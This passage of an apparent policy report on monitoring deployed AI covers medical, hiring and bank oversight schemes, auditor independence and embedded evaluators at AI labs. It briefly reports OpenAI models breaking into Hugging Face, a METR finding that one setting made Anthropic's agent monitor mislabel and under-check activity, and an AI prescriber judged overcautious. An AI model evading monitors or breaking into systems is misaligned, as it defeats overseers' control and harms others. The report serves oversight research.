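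Hospitals that volunteer probably have better records and more staff who understand AI than those that don't, so a device could look safer on the dashboards than it is in a small rural hospital. ECRI will need a common way to identify each device's software version and to establish the correct diagnosis. Otherwise, two hospitals could report different error rates for the same device because one runs an older version or follows up its patients more carefully.

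ECRI also asks clinicians to report incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who submitted them. Such reports can reveal a fault that nobody planned to measure, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody counts the uses that went well. An overworked hospital may also report fewer incidents than a careful one that makes fewer errors.

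Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* describes plans by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, for a registry in which health systems would share results on agreed measures. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports an FDA contract to develop a panel of language models that assesses AI-written radiology reports, using a million examinations. A sample that large would make rare errors easier to find, unless the whole panel overlooks them.

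### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot is smaller but has more detailed public results. The state allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common medicines, including some psychiatric drugs but no controlled substances. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old prescription and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

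Human review decreases as Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah proceeds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires a doctor to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor checks every decision after it is made. Doctors then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. An automated judge reviews all conversations throughout. Doctronic runs the judge, employs or contracts the doctors, and sends the state a monthly report with approval rates, rates of agreement, complaints and a random sample of cases.

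Five months of results came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all recommended renewals.

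The 91 per cent figure is more informative because the second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. A fair check would also send the second doctor some cases that the first had approved, without revealing the first doctor's answer. The sample was also small, since the pilot was still in its first phase and had covered at most 250 patients. If each had made one request, there would have been about 180 recommended renewals, and the margin of error on 91 per cent would be about 4 points.

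In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, doctors considered 31 per cent of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the system to approve more cases, but the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to its data sheet, which is quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Such an adjustment would make the earlier results a weaker guide to safety, because the AI would approve cases it had previously left to doctors.

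About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. But an outside team that tried to make the system misbehave had found possible vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, because the company and the state had agreed to measure safety first.

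Later phases will provide weaker protection against rare errors. If Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and 1 per cent are unsafe, a doctor who reviews a random 5 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one unsafe renewal that month. Reviewing 10 per cent raises the chance to about 63 per cent. If only one renewal in 1,000 is unsafe, the chances fall to about 5 and 10 per cent. Most of the protection would then have to come from pharmacists, patients' complaints and the automated judge. The agreement does not require Doctronic to report the judge's error rates.

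The terms may also change. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires a doctor to review all of them. The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, such as the rate of agreement with doctors, but sets no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether 91 per cent is enough to move to the next phase.

Much of the pressure for closer scrutiny came from outside the pilot. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to News From The States, the state refused because a doctor still had to approve every renewal, but said it could change or cancel the agreement if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised the board a larger role in vetting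 and oversight. The state has since set up a working group with the board and begun an independent review of the results.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, deals with software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool to substantially assist or replace human decisions must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group and for combinations of the two:

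impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer complies by publishing the figure.

In a 2024 study by researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because some may not have used a hiring tool, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer has nothing to publish or is hiding something.

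The city's consumer protection department, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls to the city's information line, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place.

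### Live testing in UK finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, runs the scheme closest in subject to the bank example, called AI Live Testing. The programme started in autumn 2025 for firms ready to use an AI system with real customers. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA and its technical partner, the testing company Advai, help each firm decide how to assess its system and what to watch once it is in use. Taking part does not exempt a firm from any rules or amount to approval.

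The programme addresses problems that supervisors in many countries share. Nassr and Mueller (2026) write in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* that limited data on which firms use AI makes the risks hard to monitor. Many of those involved also find it difficult to set fairness thresholds or to explain how human oversight should work in practice. By working with real systems, the FCA can find out which measurements a bank can produce and where the bank has no reliable correct answer to compare with, both of which would be hard to learn from reading policies.

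The FCA designed the programme to advise firms, so it is a poor test of whether monitoring catches firms that perform badly. Firms volunteer, each brings its own system, and the FCA does not ask them all the same questions. A bank that suspects its AI assistant gives bad advice has little reason to apply. The FCA could turn the lessons into a standard set of measurements for every bank, and its existing powers to demand information from regulated firms would help it collect the results.

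### Which arrangements found problems

Most of the discoveries drew partly on information from outside the firm. Satellites cast doubt on the Chinese plants' readings, school-bus cameras recorded Waymo's cars, and the Comptroller's auditors found possible violations that the city had missed. Cruise is a partial exception because the company itself held the video that contradicted its report. Regulators could still act because the law required an accurate report and they could obtain the evidence to check it.

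Frequent measurement seems to have mattered less than these outside checks. China's chimney monitors ran continuously and still produced doubtful figures. New York's audits are annual, but monthly audits would have the same weaknesses if employers could still decide that the law didn't apply to them and no result required a response.

The American power-plant rules stand out because they specify in advance what happens after each result. A failed calibration invalidates the data, missing data are replaced with a substitute value, and each excess ton of emissions carries a fixed penalty. Utah has named its measures but has not said what score would stop the pilot, although the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before they introduce a device, who has the authority to take it out of use.

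Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a scheme that mostly produced paperwork, and it produced little of it. Utah's reports have been more useful because they showed how often doctors disagreed with the AI and led to an independent review. The ECRI and FCA schemes are too new to judge by the faults they have found.

Six schemes are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, and some of the differences between them come from what they measure. There is an agreed unit for sulphur dioxide emissions but none for the quality of credit advice. New York's law does have a simple measure, the impact ratio, and could have attached a consequence to it. Instead, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool unless someone brings a case under ordinary discrimination law.

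## Who should run the monitoring and what makes it credible

A bank supervisor that wants weekly test results could run the tests in its own laboratory, pay a public-interest body to run them, or require each bank to buy them from a licensed private verifier. Outside evaluators could also work inside the AI companies to check the underlying models. These arrangements differ in who chooses the tester, who pays and who decides what the public learns. The best evidence that these differences affect the results comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

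### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee, so an auditor who reported high pollution readings could lose the client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system for two years and published the results in 2013.

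Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old audit system. In the other, which had 233 factories, a lottery assigned the auditors and a central fund paid them all the same fee. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 per cent did when the measurements were repeated. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so the old reports weren't just the result of poor equipment or training. The factories responded by cutting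 pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The cut in pollution also depended on a regulator willing to punish extreme violations. In a study published in 2018, the same team had the regulator inspect some Gujarat factories about twice as often. Inspectors found more violations, but average emissions barely fell, partly because the regulator rarely penalised any factories except the worst offenders.

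Most of this could carry over to AI. A supervisor could collect a levy from the banks, use it to pay verifiers, and assign the verifiers by lottery. It could also repeat some of their tests at random. If a verifier gave false passes to 20 of 400 banks, re-testing 40 would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. The supervisor could also look for results that cluster just below the limit. If the limit is a 5 per cent fault rate, and 60 banks report between 4 and 5 per cent while three report between 5 and 6, someone is probably adjusting the figures.

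Repeat measurements are harder to interpret for an AI assistant than for a chimney, because the bank may have changed the assistant's instructions since the first test. The supervisor should therefore re-test within a day or two and also rescore the verifier's saved replies. Paying verifiers for accuracy requires a trustworthy correct answer to compare their scores with, which for credit advice means labels from specialists. Assigning verifiers by lottery requires a reasonable number of qualified ones, and there are few for the most advanced models.

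### Comparing the four arrangements

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should build the capacity to measure AI systems themselves instead of relying on what companies tell them. A laboratory inside the regulator can use the regulator's legal powers directly, keep its test accounts secret and repeat a test the same day if the result looks suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute, though not a regulator, shows that a government can recruit people who do this work well. But the laboratory would depend on politicians for its budget and priorities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes, used to have "safety" in its name and has since "re-focused" on the science of measurement, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). That change may be sensible, but a future government could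 redirect a laboratory away from work that the government found inconvenient.

A contracted public-interest body can offer better pay and hire faster than a regulator, but it has an interest in pleasing whoever renews its contract. The US Food and Drug Administration hired one such body, the nonprofit ECRI, to monitor medical AI. In an older example from aviation, the nonprofit MITRE runs a programme for the US aviation regulator that pools safety data from airlines. The airlines share the data partly because the regulator has agreed not to use it to punish them. A bank supervisor that made the same promise could get fuller logs, but it would need other evidence to fine anyone.

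Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have argued for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers to achieve them, and firms choose among the verifiers. Competition should produce better tests than a public agency would write, but it could also produce more lenient ones, as in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government can withdraw the licence of a verifier that fails to achieve the outcomes. To do that, the government has to measure the outcomes itself, so it still needs a laboratory, though perhaps a smaller one.

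Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have access to a company's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the research group GovAI, makes the most detailed case for them. It cites on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing as precedents. Public officials with legal powers do much of that inspection, but the first embedded evaluators in AI work by agreement with the companies.

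| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Access | Cost | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator's laboratory | Strong against firms, weaker against politicians | Limited by public pay | Whatever the law allows | Shared across all firms | Same day once connected |
| Contracted public-interest body | Good if the regulator alone pays | Often good in its own field | Through the regulator, or by promising confidentiality | Shared, plus contract management | Slow to start, then fast |
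| Licensed private verifier | Weak if the firm chooses and pays | Could grow with demand | Through the firm's contract | Each firm pays for its own tests | Fast, but the firm may control the timing |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the terms of entry | High, but very few people | Deepest | High for each firm | Slow to negotiate, then fast |

Costs differ enormously with the number of firms. The weekly programme for 400 banks would cost about 530,000 dollars a year in calls, judging and human checks. Ten permanent staff at 150,000 dollars each would bring the total to about 2 million, or 5,000 dollars a bank. If each bank instead paid a private verifier 50,000 dollars a year, the banks would spend 20 million dollars between them, much of it on writing similar questions. (The salary and the fee are assumptions.)

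Embedding staff at the banks would take far too many people. The evaluation group Apollo Research has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. The same effort at 400 banks would take 800 person-years. Teams of that size are realistic at the handful of companies that make the most advanced models.

A supervisor in the bank example would therefore do best to run the tests itself or through a contractor, and to own the questions and results either way. Private verifiers could help with extra work, such as connecting the software to each bank, as long as the supervisor assigns and pays them.

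### Bills that require or license verifiers

A law can require firms to hire an outside auditor without restricting who that auditor can be. Illinois' SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among current regulatory requirements, requires large developers of advanced AI to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. The developer therefore hires its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. An annual audit would also miss most changes to a model.

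California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took the licensing approach. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. The nonprofit Fathom promoted the idea. This protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also make lenient certifiers more attractive to them. If a certifier's test missed a fault in an AI assistant and the fault harmed a customer, the developer's certification could still make it harder for the customer to sue.

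Interest in compulsory audits has spread well beyond these two states. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted them, and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. Developers have preferred to keep some discretion. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice at the leading companies that belong to this industry group. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to confirm the companies' own findings or add expertise. Such assessments are useful for quality control, but a firm that decides when they are appropriate can avoid one when it is most needed.

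### How the EU judges independence

The EU has two sets of rules, because outside evaluators can work either for the Commission or for the company.

When the European Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model on its behalf, Article 3 of its implementing regulation requires it to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. It must also consider contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests, protect confidential material and stay independent throughout the appointment. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if new circumstances put the expert's independence in serious doubt.

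The 12-month rule is a factor to weigh rather than a ban, probably because a ban would exclude many of the best candidates. Apollo's work at OpenAI began with an agreement announced in November 2026 and should last four months. A contract with OpenAI also counts in an evaluation of Google, so if the Commission refused everyone with a contract in the past year, Apollo could not evaluate any company's model until about spring 2028. An unpaid agreement would count too.

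Article 3 covers experts' past ties to companies better than their future ones, since it sets no waiting period before an expert can take a job with a company they have just evaluated. The same regulation is stricter with outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's file for a provider. They must tell the Commission if they join that provider, or another firm in the same markets, within three years of the investigation. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, as Charnock and colleagues note.

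Under Article 4, the Commission can publish a call for experts and keep a standing list, from which it can appoint people without a new competition. It can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel. If it has to start from an empty list, a new version of the model could be released before it appoints an expert.

Companies hire some evaluators themselves. Those that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The AI Office is working on a way to score such evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July and published its report on the discussion in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field they are testing and be free of the provider's managerial,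 financial and operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. A public score could help a company choose a good evaluator, but the company could still choose the most lenient one with a passing score.

On 27 November the AI Office asked for proposals on embedded evaluation, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves nearly everything open: how much access evaluators need, how long they should stay, who should grade them, when a company may delay or redact a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or wait a set period before changing jobs. The answers could turn a voluntary practice into something closer to continuous monitoring, though the workshop creates no obligations.

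### Embedded evaluation in practice

The argument for placing evaluators inside a company is that some faults can't be seen from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Companies also use their models internally before release, when the risk depends as much on the company's controls as on the model.

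Two short trials support this. In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing one setting caused the software to mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

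In July and August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Being on site gave them answers to follow-up questions and a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

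GovAI, Apollo and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations, have each proposed conditions for longer arrangements. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refuses a request should give a specific reason. Serious problems would go to a senior employee, then to the board, and then to a government body if the company still failed to deal with them.

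More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter would bar evaluators from accepting pay that depends on their findings and from having other significant business with the company they evaluate. Its conditions also include having several evaluation organisations at each company, partly so that the public can see where they disagree, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding.

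Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on checking a developer's specific safety claims and publicly reporting the results. One claim in Apollo's work at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. This is definite enough for an evaluator to try to disprove. But if the company writes the claims, it can leave out the ones it doubts, so evaluators also need time to look for problems that nobody has mentioned.

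The first agreements fall well short of these proposals. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. In November OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

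| Term | What the proposals ask for | Transluce's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Continuous | Six weeks; both sides intend a more complete assessment in early 2027, with details still open |
| Access | The same as senior staff who assess similar risks | A few models, selected evaluations and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Staff | Independent of the company | OpenAI approves each person |
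| Payment | Nothing that depends on the findings | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Detailed reports, with narrow grounds for redaction | OpenAI can ask for the removal of any non-public information; no results on unreleased models |
| Disputes | The board, then a government body in serious cases | OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of its foundation's board |

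Some of these limits are reasonable for a first trial, and Transluce can say publicly what OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal models is more damaging, because access to those models is a main reason for embedding anyone. The full report will go to the board's safety committee but won't be made public.

Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects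 to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it breaks Altman's promise. Mowshowitz quotes another of Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would know that information is missing but not what it is.

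None of this yet monitors a deployed system week by week. But an embedded team could help the bank supervisor with problems that are hard to solve from outside. It could see when the provider changes a model, check that the supervisor gets the same version as everyone else, and confirm that usage logs are complete. The agreement would have to let the team share this information with the supervisor, and OpenAI's current agreements focus on other matters.

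### Holding the monitor to account

A supervisor that publishes failure rates for banks can do serious damage if a figure is wrong, so it should meet the standards it sets for others. Outsiders first need to know how it measures. Canada's innovation department, ISED, asks evaluators in its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* to explain what they are measuring, how they did it and why the method suits the purpose. It also asks them to describe the context well enough for readers to judge how far the results apply elsewhere. For the bank supervisor, this means publishing the automated judge's error rates for each property and language.

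Someone outside the supervisor should be able to reproduce the results. In the principles on its website, the UK AI Security Institute calls for reports that make this possible and for checks such as reading transcripts. Because the test questions are secret, the supervisor would give a second laboratory confidential access to them. Rescoring a random 5 per cent of each week's replies (40,000 replies) with a different judge would cost about 160 dollars at the prices given earlier. That would reveal where the judges disagree, and specialists could read a sample of those replies to find out which judge was right. The second laboratory should also put some questions to the banks itself, because rescoring can't show whether the supervisor recorded the replies correctly.

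Banks need a way to contest a finding before it damages them. The supervisor could send the bank the failed replies, allow it three weeks to respond, and then have specialists who did not work on the original test make the final decision. For urgent faults, such as an assistant that reveals other customers' balances, it could order a temporary fix first and hear the bank afterwards. The supervisor should publish how many findings the specialists overturn. Because banks will contest the doubtful findings, overturning 15 of 100 contested findings would not mean that 15 per cent of all findings are wrong. A sudden rise in the number overturned would still be a good reason to inspect the judge.

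The supervisor should also have to act on findings, or at least explain why it hasn't. US transport law offers a model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. However, the transport secretary must reply to its safety recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A bank supervisor could have 30 days from a confirmed finding to order a correction, open a case or publish its reasons for doing neither. The deadline would also protect banks from findings that stay open for months without a decision.

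### Objections and replies

Joe Bak-Coleman argues that AI's outside evaluators are too close to the industry to judge it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the links between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, including shared board members and advisers, former AI company staff, and donors connected to the effective altruism movement. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

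These links don't prove that any finding was biased, and METR did report embarrassing weaknesses at Anthropic. People who have worked in AI companies may also be the best at finding what those companies overlook. But the concern about future invitations is hard to answer while companies choose their evaluators. Even when companies don't pay them, these evaluators are in a position similar to that of Gujarat's auditors under the old system. The secure funding and protection from retaliation that the forum's letter asks for would help, but having a regulator assign the evaluators would help more. The people who set the proposed conditions also overlap with those who would do the work. Staff of METR and Transluce signed the forum's letter, as did Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the GovAI paper.

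Public officials can also become too close to firms. A 2009 review by David Beim, a finance professor, for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the Bank's supervisors had been too deferential to banks. The US nuclear regulator limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, normally to seven years. A bank supervisor could rotate its staff more often, since they test through software and need less time to learn each site.

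Monitoring may also make people trust systems they shouldn't. Europe's experience with breast implants shows how this can happen. TÜV Rheinland, a private German firm that the EU authorises to check medical devices, certified the quality system of the French manufacturer PIP. PIP was secretly filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, and it knew in advance when inspectors would visit. French authorities withdrew the implants in 2010. The certificate covered PIP's procedures, but patients could easily have taken it as a judgement on the implants.

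A supervisor can reduce this risk by publishing narrow statements. It can accurately report that "we found no missing fee warnings in 200 test questions in German", but not that "this assistant is safe". Even the narrow result is compatible with a fault rate of about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 bad answers in a million similar conversations. Unannounced tests and checks of real logs also help. Some customers will still read a pass as a guarantee, so the bank should not be allowed to advertise it.

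The paperwork from a false alarm is a heavier burden for a bank with one compliance officer than for a bank with a hundred. Under the earlier assumptions, the first weekly test alone would give each bank a false alarm about every two weeks. A re-test cuts that to about one every 40 weeks, so the supervisor should finish the re-test before contacting a bank. The supervisor can also divide the cost by number of customers. If the banks had 20 million customers in total and paid the 2 million dollars in proportion, a bank with 5,000 customers would owe about 500 dollars a year. Many small banks buy the same assistant from the same supplier, which could build one test connection for all of them.

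A single shared testing tool keeps costs down, but one mistake in it would affect every verdict. If the judge doesn't recognise a misleading description of variable interest rates, all 400 banks could pass, and the tool's fault would look like good practice by the banks. Banks would also concentrate on whatever the tool measures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this effect in a simulated market with six AI companies and 51 types of customer. The companies learned which investments raised their scores, and scores drifted away from what customers needed. Making the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers chose many of the simulation's rules and present its results as ideas to investigate, not predictions.

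The supervisor can limit the damage by having a second team build another tool, with its own questions and judge, to test the same ten properties. Half the banks would be tested with the first tool in one quarter and the second in the next, and the other half in the reverse order. If both halves fail more often on the second tool, the difference comes from the tools rather than the banks. Writing the second set of questions would cost about 30,000 dollars at the earlier rate. The teams should work from the same legal duties but not share examples, or both tools may contain the same mistake.
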